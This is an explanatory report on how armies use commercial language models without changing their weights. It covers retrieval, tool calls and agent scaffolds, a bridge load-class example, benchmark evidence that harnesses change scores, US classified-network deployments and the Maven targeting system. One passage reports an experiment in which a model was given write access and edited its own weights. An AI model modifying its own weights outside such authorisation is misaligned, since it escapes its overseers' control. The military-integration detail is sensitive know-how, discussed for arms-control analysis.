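# Military use of commercial AI models without changing their weights

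## Model weights and the software around them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models for general customers, and armed forces now use some of them. Armed forces can use a model for military work without retraining it by connecting it to their own databases, sensors and planning software. Whether this matters for arms control depends on which of a system's abilities come from the model's weights and which come from the rest of the system.

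### Weights, and why they stay fixed

Weights are numbers, which Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes as the parameters that set the strength of the connections between a network's artificial neurons. A trained model is one particular configuration of billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, software repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. What the model learns about grammar, geography or bridge engineering is spread across the weights, so it is hard to find the ones that encode any given fact.

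Using a model is a different computation from training it. The software runs the input through the weights, gets a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one and repeats. None of these steps changes the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the online AI publication Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights, and that a chatbot's apparent memory of its users comes from a separate database. Developers have reasons to keep the weights fixed during use. Training on new material tends to erase what a model learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every conversation.

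Companies release new versions of their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes developers fine-tuning their models (training them further) after release to keep them up to date. So "the same weights" means the same version of a model, and different versions can have the same product name.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's response as y ~ M_θ(· | x; π). The response y is a random draw that depends on the weights θ, the problem x and the settings π, which include the prompt. Fine-tuning changes θ, while databases and tools change x, π or what other software does with y.

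Their paper also describes an exception to the freeze. They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5 family, its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a Python session in which it could overwrite the weights. The edit from its best session raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models from the same family, with the same task and tools, either made no edit or made edits that wrecked them. This is one preprint on one model family, and the experimenters had to give the models write access first. Still, it shows that weights stay frozen because of how people set up their servers, and anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware could let it change its weights.

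### Retrieval, tool calls and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Engineers have not settled on a name for the software that surrounds the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the harness turns the model's output into actions, while the scaffold adds tools and memory. Here, "scaffold" refers to both.

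Retrieval is the simplest thing a scaffold can add. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts a collection of documents into passages and builds an index, which stores each passage in a searchable form, as words or as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a query, ranks the passages against it, and pastes the best few into the model's input beside the question. The model then answers from the combined text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used this method with ten language models, off-the-shelf search software and Wikipedia, without any retraining.

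Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the effect as turning a recall problem into a recognition problem. The fact no longer has to be in the weights, because it is in the input and the model only has to use it. The point of failure moves to the search. Irrelevant results distract the model, and a record that the search misses is of no use to the system.

A tool call lets a model's output trigger other software. The scaffold lists the available tools in the model's input, with the details each one requires. To use a tool, the model outputs a short, structured request that names it and fills in those details. Ordinary code detects the request, runs the matching program and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. *SIA* lists programs for file access, code execution and dataset lookups, among others. The model does not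 access the data directly, and if the scaffold's builders have not connected a program to the name in the request, nothing runs. The ability to write a sensible request is stored in the weights, though, because developers train their models to use tools.

An agent repeats this cycle to pursue a goal. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a way of prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions, and *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the resulting loop. The model writes a "thought", which interprets the situation and plans the next step, and then an "action", which is a tool call. The tool's result, the "observation", becomes part of the input for the next thought. If the observation contradicts the plan, the model can revise the plan without human intervention.

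The scaffold's code contains the loop, any limit on the number of steps, and any point where a person has to approve, while the plans come from the model's weights. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) cites recent work that identifies the harness, rather than the model, as the main influence on an agent's performance, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cautions that a scaffold does not turn a weak model into a competent agent.

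### Three bridges and a 60-tonne vehicle

Suppose an army officer asks which of three bridges can carry a 60-tonne tracked vehicle. NATO armies give each vehicle and bridge a number called its Military Load Classification, or class. A vehicle may cross if its class is lower than the bridge's, according to MacDonald and Wight, two former Canadian military engineers writing in *Canadian Army Today*.

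A vehicle's class is close to its weight, but Sia (2021), in *Military Load Classification*, a US Army briefing, shows that it also depends on the vehicle's length and width. An Abrams tank of up to 70 US tons has a class equal to its weight, but at 80 tons its class is 99. Units matter too. Sixty tonnes is about 66 US tons, so a 60-tonne vehicle with the dimensions of an Abrams has a class of about 66. If North Bridge has class 50, Mill Bridge 60 and Station Bridge 80, only Station Bridge is rated for it. An officer who matched 60 tonnes to class 60 would wrongly accept Mill Bridge too.

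When the model is used without other software, its input contains only the question. The weights may well supply general knowledge, such as what a load class is and how to convert tonnes into US tons, but they are unlikely to contain the ratings of three minor bridges. The best available reply is an explanation of the method and a request for the ratings, but the model may instead present invented ratings as fact, since language models sometimes fabricate information.

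With retrieval, the model can also use the army's engineering records. *Military Bridge Classification*, by Buchenau and Spannaus, describes the German military's assessment software, BRASSCO NG, which calculates a bridge's class from a file that includes its span lengths, supports, materials, width and condition. Retrieval software indexes files like these, searches for the three bridges and places their records in the input, along with the vehicle's data sheet. The model then compares the vehicle's class, 66, with the bridges' classes, 50, 60 and 80, and names Station Bridge. Even a correct comparison could produce a dangerous answer if a record omits the lane condition. One girder bridge in the paper has class 98 for tracked vehicles in a single lane but class 20 in two lanes.

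With a route planner connected, the officer can ask for a route as well as a bridge. The model turns the question into a tool call with the vehicle's class, starting point and destination. The planner checks the bridges and returns a route over Station Bridge, which the model puts into a sentence. Software of this kind is much older than today's language models. Work began more than two decades ago on the Canadian program that MacDonald and Wight describe, which marks each bridge "Go" or "No-Go" for a vehicle or group of vehicles. After the British Columbia floods of November 2021, one of its modules helped to estimate the classes of over 3,000 bridges in less than two days. The language model adds mostly convenience here, because it lets the officer ask in plain words.

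The scaffold adds more when the planner is part of an agent's loop. Suppose the planner reports that a flood has closed the road to Station Bridge. The scaffold adds this report to the model's input, and the model then sends a request about Mill Bridge under special crossing conditions, such as NATO's "Caution" crossing, in which the vehicle drives along the centreline at reduced speed. The planner calculates whether Mill Bridge can take the vehicle under those conditions. If the scaffold includes an approval step, the system then holds the new route until the officer accepts it.

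The weights are identical in every column below.

| What the answer needs | Model alone | With engineering records | With a route planner in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question, wording the reply | Weights | Weights | Weights |
| Class of each bridge | Weights, if anywhere | Records | Records |
| Class of the vehicle | Weights, as an estimate | Data sheet | Data sheet |
| Comparing vehicle with bridge | Weights | Weights | Planner |
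| Finding a road | Absent | Absent | Planner |
| Choosing the next request | Absent | Absent | Weights |
| Running the request, enforcing approval | Absent | Absent | Scaffold |

By the last column, the model does none of the military engineering in the question, which is comparing the vehicle with the bridge, but it still chooses what to try next.

### Military conversion

Military conversion here means a change in what a deployed system can do for a military user. The deployed system is the model together with its scaffold, data, tools, permissions and human operators. A conversion need not involve a weapon or any change to the model itself. This definition is broad enough to include trivial changes, such as adding an index of canteen menus. How much a conversion matters depends on what it newly allows the user to do. A single connection can have more than one use. MacDonald and Wight note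 that the bridge software can also work out which routes are open to an opposing force, if the user knows enough about that force's vehicles.

Converting a model by fine-tuning changes its weights. The army would collect thousands of past bridge assessments and train the model on them until it could assess a bridge from a description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a civilian equivalent, in which developers train a general-purpose model further on a large body of radiological images. If engineers later reinforce Mill Bridge, the army has to retrain the model or edit its weights to update the information they hold about that bridge. Zhou and colleagues warn that either method can have side effects on the model's other abilities.

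Conversion by connection changes what reaches the model, or what its output can trigger, without changing the weights. The bridge records and the route planner are both examples. An engineer can correct a rating by editing one record, and the new ability disappears when someone cuts the connection.

A system can combine retrieval with fine-tuning, and the name of a technique does not reliably show whether the weights changed. The usual name for retrieval is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), whose method included fine-tuning. Many later RAG systems leave the model's weights unchanged, but the term "RAG" in a contract does not establish that. Another common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of extra weights and adds them to a frozen base model. The original file stays identical,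 but LoRA counts as fine-tuning because new training has changed the weights that determine the output.

An army that starts by connecting a commercial model to a database could also end up with new trained parameters. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to train an add-on memory on what a model does with retrieved documents, so the system can later reuse that knowledge without searching for it. Anyone who says that a military system runs an unmodified commercial model therefore has to find out which weights it runs.

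Suppose governments agree to limit military AI and let inspectors examine model weights, either by comparing them with a declared copy or by testing the model. One army has fine-tuned a commercial model to help select targets. Another has connected the same commercial model, with its weights unchanged, to classified databases and weapons software that give it a similar function. Whether weight inspections would miss the second army's system depends on how much of the military function in real deployments comes from the model and how much from the software and data connected to it, and on what inspectors could learn about either from the weights.

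## What software adds when the weights stay fixed

One way to measure what a scaffold contributes is to run the same test twice with the same model, changing only the software around it. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI systems, published an unusually clean comparison of this kind. OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

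### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells that changes only when the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trial and error. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The comparison used 55 games that the foundation does not publish.

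An AI system scores (h/a)² for each level it completes, where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and a is the number the system took. If the human needed 10 actions and the system took 100, the system scores 1% for that level. It scores nothing for unfinished levels. People can solve every game, but the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two scaffolds the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets the model decide what to write in visible notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's interface to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compact long conversations, replacing them with a shorter summary.

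About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why these features matter so much by examining the failures of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With both features switched on, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra found an effect in the same direction.

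| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and over 61 when both use no reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The better runs also cost less, because a model that retains its conclusions does not have to work them out again.

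Neither feature gave Astra any information about the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and the Standard harness removes that access. So the comparison is evidence of how much ability a scaffold can suppress as well as add.

The gap on these games is a poor guide to military tasks. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. They also give the player an accurate picture after every action and wait for the next one, so a good record of past moves contains most of what the player needs to win. A headquarters works from reports that are late or wrong, sometimes because an opponent delayed or falsified them, and a good memory does not correct a false report.

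The scoring also exaggerates differences. A player who finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 63%, slightly less than a player who played four of five levels perfectly but never finished the last. For many planning tasks, only the first player's result would be good enough to use.

Gains from a harness do not carry over reliably between games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with and without it.

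### Larger and smaller effects elsewhere

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions and then ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, with the same model in all three roles. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out.

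The largest effect was on Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The plain loop had a different set of tools, so the 28-point gap reflects both tools and structure. The gap also excludes runs that hit a software fault at the provider, and counting those as failures halves it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro allows a cleaner comparison, because the fault did not affect it and two of the scaffolds shared a set of tools. In those two, it scored 75% at $0.41 per correct answer with the rater, and 86% at $0.23 when it only planned and then acted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best and worst of the three scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

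In mathematics, Google's AI co-mathematician places Gemini 3.1 Pro in a scaffold that pursues several approaches in parallel and requires each to be reviewed. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the system on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems, entering the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, compared with 19% for the base model. Because the scaffold adds branches, reviews and tools together, the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

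Some comparisons find no significant benefit from specialised software. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether commercial coding scaffolds beat its own general-purpose ones. It measured time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an agent completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate actions. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times its original budget of 8 million tokens (fragments of text) barely changed its result.

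All four of METR's scaffolds let the model run commands, see what happened and try again, so the null result applies to refinements of that loop, not to the loop itself. Refinements can still affect cost. In public leaderboard data on 18 models, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in which a scaffold designed for one benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They also found that the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

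### Six steps at 80%

Catching mistakes is much of what a good scaffold does, and it can matter a lot in long tasks because each step adds a chance of failure. Suppose a task has six steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and the task fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.8⁶, or 26%.

If a checker catches every failure and allows one retry, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time, and the whole six-step task succeeds 0.96⁶, or 78%, of the time. The weights have not changed, and the model is no better at any single attempt. The system needs an average of 1.2 attempts per step, plus the checking.

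In practice, checkers miss some failures, and retries often repeat the first mistake. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the chance that the checker catches a failure, and r the chance that the retry then works. If the checker never rejects good work, a step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × c × r.

| Failures caught (c) | Retries that work (r) | One step | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
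| No checker | No retry | 80% | 26% |
| 100% | 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% | 46% |
| 100% | 20% | 84% | 35% |
| 50% | 20% | 82% | 30% |

Almost all of the gain disappears when the checker is mediocre and the model tends to repeat its errors. In the bridge example, a model that confuses a vehicle's weight in tonnes with its load class will probably make the same mistake when asked to retry.

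Both problems appear in a system for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) collected up to 29 answers to each puzzle from three commercial models and had GPT-5.2 read all the reasoning and choose two answers. The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90. The system mixes three models, so this is not strictly a same-model comparison, but Land did not retrain any of them.

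The 29 answers were far from independent. On one puzzle, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer, another 8 gave a second wrong answer, and only one was right, which the judges picked. Across the 167 test items, the judges got seven more right than a majority vote would have, but on 17 items they chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. GPT-5.2, which was also the judge, produced 21 of the 29 attempts, and Land acknowledges that it may favour answers in its own style.

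Starace's results fit the same mechanism. When a tool call went wrong partway through one of the harder questions, the scaffold with a rater still reached the right answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the plain loop. The difference in tools confounds this comparison too, and Starace does not claim to know the cause.

The source of the checks therefore matters a lot in a military system. A route planner that applies engineering rules is a good check on a language model because it does not share the model's errors. No equivalent calculation can determine whether a blurred shape is a tank or a tractor, and asking the same model again may produce the same mistake. An agent can also retry some steps, such as calculating a route, but not irreversible ones, such as firing a shell.

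### Do better models need less scaffolding?

The idea that outside software can substitute for a bigger model is a few years old. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed the techniques of the time and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvements. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. One agent scaffold, which required no training, improved results on a programming test by as much as a more than tenfold increase would have, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. Several of the other techniques involved some fine-tuning, so the survey's overall figures don't show how much software adds when the weights stay fixed.

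Such gains will probably shrink. Land predicts that the gap between his system and a single model will narrow as models improve, and within months a single model had overtaken the system's score. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that outsiders wrapped around a model, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The foundation expects the best general ideas in today's harnesses to be built into models too.

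The opposing view is that the weights hold abilities which only the right scaffold brings out, and that stronger models hold more of them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games when made to write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened. ARC Prize has not verified that score. The figure probably overstates how much the scaffold helps, because the public games are easier than the private ones and the team reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

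Starace's test is better evidence. The registered prediction was that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. It held for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, where the gaps between scaffolds were 25, 13 and 3 points, from the weakest model to the strongest. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

Both views can be right. On any fixed task, better models catch up with what older models did with scaffolding, but people then give them harder tasks, where scaffolding matters again. Training can replace only some kinds of scaffolding. Developers can train a model to plan, check its work and keep good notes, but however good it becomes, new drone reconnaissance and permission to send an order must still come from outside the weights.

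### Testing a model and testing a system

Testing a set of weights requires running them inside some software, so the score measures the two together. TNW admits that its own launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately, on the grounds that they measure different things.

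A fair test for comparing models can be a poor guide to what an army could do with one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. That is sensible for ranking models, because a custom harness contains its designers' knowledge of the task. But an army that connects a model to its own databases and planning software is building a custom harness, and it wants that harness to contain as much of its specialists' knowledge as possible.

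Testers can narrow the gap in two ways. Gundlach and colleagues say that testers who want to find a system's maximum capability should run the model in several scaffolds and take the best result. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures below the level of measured ability thought dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements. Both methods help with improvements to the loop, such as better memory or checking, but neither method specifies how large the margin should be when the enhancement is a classified database the tester has never seen.

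Laboratory tests of a model can also overstate what a system built on it can do. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in Starace's study, answered only 23% of the easier questions in the scaffold that planned first, half its score in its best scaffold. A badly designed military system could likewise perform worse than its model does in the laboratory. To find out what the system in the bridge example can do, a tester would need the engineering records and the route planner, or realistic substitutes for them, along with the weights.

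## How commercial models reached classified networks

Much of the information that would make a language model useful to an army is classified, and a public chatbot cannot access it. Before an American unit can use a commercial model on classified data, someone has to install the model in a government cloud, get security approval, give people accounts and connect the data. Companies and officials tend to announce the early steps, so an announcement is weak evidence that anyone has completed the later ones.

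### Security approval and Impact Levels

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Levels 5 and above are the most relevant to this section.

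| Impact Level | Information | Commercial AI announced for it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sensitive but unclassified, including unclassified national security systems | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil |
| 6 | Classified up to SECRET | Claude in Palantir's platform (2024), products from eight companies (2026) |
| 7 | Above SECRET | Products from eight companies (2026) |

The guide stops at SECRET. It publishes DISA's requirements for Level 6 but neither defines Level 7 nor lists requirements for it. The change log for an earlier edition, *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, records that DISA deleted a section on clouds above SECRET to reduce confusion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

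A company that wants to offer a Level 6 service builds a separate copy of its cloud for government customers. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a closed environment whose only outside connection is to SIPRNet, the military's SECRET network. An independent assessor checks the service against a list of security controls. DISA reviews the findings and, if it accepts the risk, grants a provisional authorisation. The authorisation covers only that service. A company that runs its software on another firm's cloud inherits that cloud's security, but its own software still needs an authorisation.

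DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets out what the military customer does next. DISA calls this customer, usually a programme manager, the mission owner. An official responsible for the programme's risks must grant an "authority to operate" before the system is used. The mission owner must secure the data and manage users' identities, and should hold the encryption keys for stored files.

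These checks mainly concern security. One control locks an administrator's account after three failed logins, and another restricts by nationality who can be an administrator. The Impact Levels reflect how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Integrity here means that nobody has improperly altered the data, but a model can still misread unaltered data. In the bridge example, a service could meet all these requirements and still match a 60-tonne vehicle to a class 60 bridge.

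The military may test the accuracy of its models separately, but it has published little about how. In a letter of 6 July 2026 to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Warren (2026) asked how the department validates AI-generated targeting information and what tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. Warren, a critic of the department's AI contracts, wrote that the department had given neither Congress nor the public meaningful details of its testing and safeguards.

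An outsider also cannot tell from a service's security authorisation which model weights it runs. DISA expects the infrastructure of a Level 6 service to be "an exact or close copy" of the company's commercial infrastructure, but infrastructure here means the cloud that hosts the model, not the weights.

### Claude, Amazon and Palantir

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* claims that the company was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks and that it has supported the military since June 2024. Its models reached the government through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in AWS's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in AWS GovCloud.

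Anthropic also changed its contracts to let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of possible military activity, but kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. Permissions are part of a deployed system, so changing them can give a model a new government use without further training.

An agency that obtains a model through a marketplace listing still needs software, called a scaffold in this report, to connect the model to its own information. In November 2024 Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, announced that it had put the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside its AI Platform. Palantir supplied the scaffold and hosted the system in its own Level 6 environment. AWS supplied the cloud and SageMaker, a managed service through which customers used the models.

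Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. It promised faster analysis of large amounts of data, but the only concrete result in its announcement came from an American insurance company, where it said 78 AI agents had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This vendor claim about civilian work does not show how well the same software handled intelligence.

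In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models it said were custom-built for national security customers. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could operate in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). After that, a Claude model on a classified network could differ from the one sold to the public.

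The next month, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed larger agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop agents for military, intelligence and administrative work (CDAO, 2025). The department could spend up to $200 million under each one. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement and planned "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". Taken literally, that means new weights, but this plan alone does not show that Anthropic delivered such a model.

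### The agreements of 1 May 2026

The next set of deals involved more companies and higher classification levels. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The announcement first listed seven companies, and Oracle joined a few hours later. Anthropic was absent because of a dispute with the department over contract terms.

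The release commits the eight companies to providing resources for deployment but gives no date by which any product would be running. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was now approved for both levels. A Pentagon spokesperson also told it that some of the companies were still finalising contract details. The department did not announce what it would pay, if anything. The release does not show which products had completed the approval process, because it names only companies and DISA authorises particular services.

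The eight agreements did not necessarily provide eight models. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the group included open-source suppliers and makers of proprietary models, as well as infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had still not publicly released a model two months later, when Warren wrote her letter.

Some of the models were in use by September. Michael told reporters that users of Maven, a military system built on Palantir's software, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better than Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His remarks are evidence that the models had been installed and were being used, but weak evidence of their quality, because he was defending his own decision to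 change suppliers.

### GenAI.mil and its agents

The May announcement also included figures of 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents. These all come from GenAI.mil, an unclassified service, so they don't measure AI use on classified networks.

The War Department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini for Government at Level 5. The department said at launch that this version of Gemini used retrieval and could check its answers against Google Search. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department intends ChatGPT Mil for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. Its first features include chat, files and custom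 GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task.

In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the department's news service, Lopez calls the Gemini product a "special version". That could mean that the model has different weights, or only that the same weights run with different software and security settings.

The number of users grew quickly. Michael said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and GenAI.mil had over 1.6 million users by 23 June (CDAO, 2026). The second figure includes everyone who has ever used the platform, and many may have tried it only once or twice. In the first five months, 1.3 million people sent "tens of millions" of prompts, an average of between 15 and 76 each. Michael's example of a simple use was writing a job description, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s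 AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Fortune noted that the quality of the resulting work was still unproven.

Most of the interest in agents began in March 2026, when Google added a tool for building them to GenAI.mil. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) presents the tool as a way to build agents for unclassified work. The War Department's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes these agents as "custom AI assistants" that staff can make without writing code. They can take in data from various sources, carry out several steps and be shared between colleagues. Examples include writing after-action reports and turning images into memos.

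Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported that staff had built over 103,000 of these agents and run 1.1 million sessions with them by mid-April. That is about 11 sessions per agent, so many of them were probably experiments or tools for a single job. At the same pace, the total would have reached roughly 150,000 by 1 May, when the department was claiming hundreds of thousands. Either staff had started building agents faster or the department, whose release does not define an agent, was counting something else as well.

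In September an official with access to GenAI.mil described it to Vincent very differently: "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." The official also said they could not use the system inside their inbox, and that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model and receive its replies. Without one, a unit cannot write its own scaffold around the model and has to use the platform's own features.

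The two accounts probably use "agent" in different senses. Agent Designer makes assistants that run inside Gemini, whereas the official seems to have wanted agents that could work in other programs, such as email. A July 2026 photograph published with Vincent's article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so at least some staff could build them in the department's sense. The official may also have lacked access to the tool or not known about it. Although the complaint comes from one anonymous person, it is a good reason not to read the department's totals as a count of software acting independently across military systems.

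### What a connection to the network leaves out

An officer with a chat window on the SECRET network can paste in a SECRET engineering report and ask for a summary, which is an improvement over a public chatbot. In the bridge example, though, the officer would still have to supply the bridge ratings.

For the model to find the ratings itself, the mission owner has to connect it to the engineering records and decide which of them this officer may see. To plan a route, the model also has to be connected to the route planner, and to send an order, it needs permission to write to another system. Someone could approve access to the records and refuse the rest, and the Impact Level would be the same whichever were approved.

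A higher Impact Level also does not mean that a model has a more military function. DISA's guide allows unclassified mission data at Levels 4 and 5, and its Level 4 category specifically includes data used in direct support of military operations. A Level 5 model connected to a supply database could do more for an operation than a Level 6 model with only a chat window. One of the clearest new connections on GenAI.mil was administrative. In June 2026, CDAO announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, an application for searching the department's policies, onto the platform.

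The department has also put models into software that already holds military data. Alongside the 2025 awards, CDAO said it was providing AI models inside Advana, its analytics platform, and inside the Maven Smart System, so that staff could use them in their existing work.

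## The Maven Smart System and the Iran strikes

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American forces planned their part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that includes a commercial language model. This is the most prominent case so far of such a model being used in a large combat operation, and public accounts conflict on what the model did.

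### What Maven consists of

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with image-recognition models, at a time when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes the wider programme, which includes the image models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform Palantir runs on its own software. "Maven" below means the platform.

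Maven starts with data feeds. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the sources.

Image-recognition models search the pictures and video. When one of them finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the operator's screen, and a person can confirm or reject the label. Engineers often train such models on data from the field where the models will be used. So Maven almost certainly contains some weights trained for a military purpose, whichever language model it uses.

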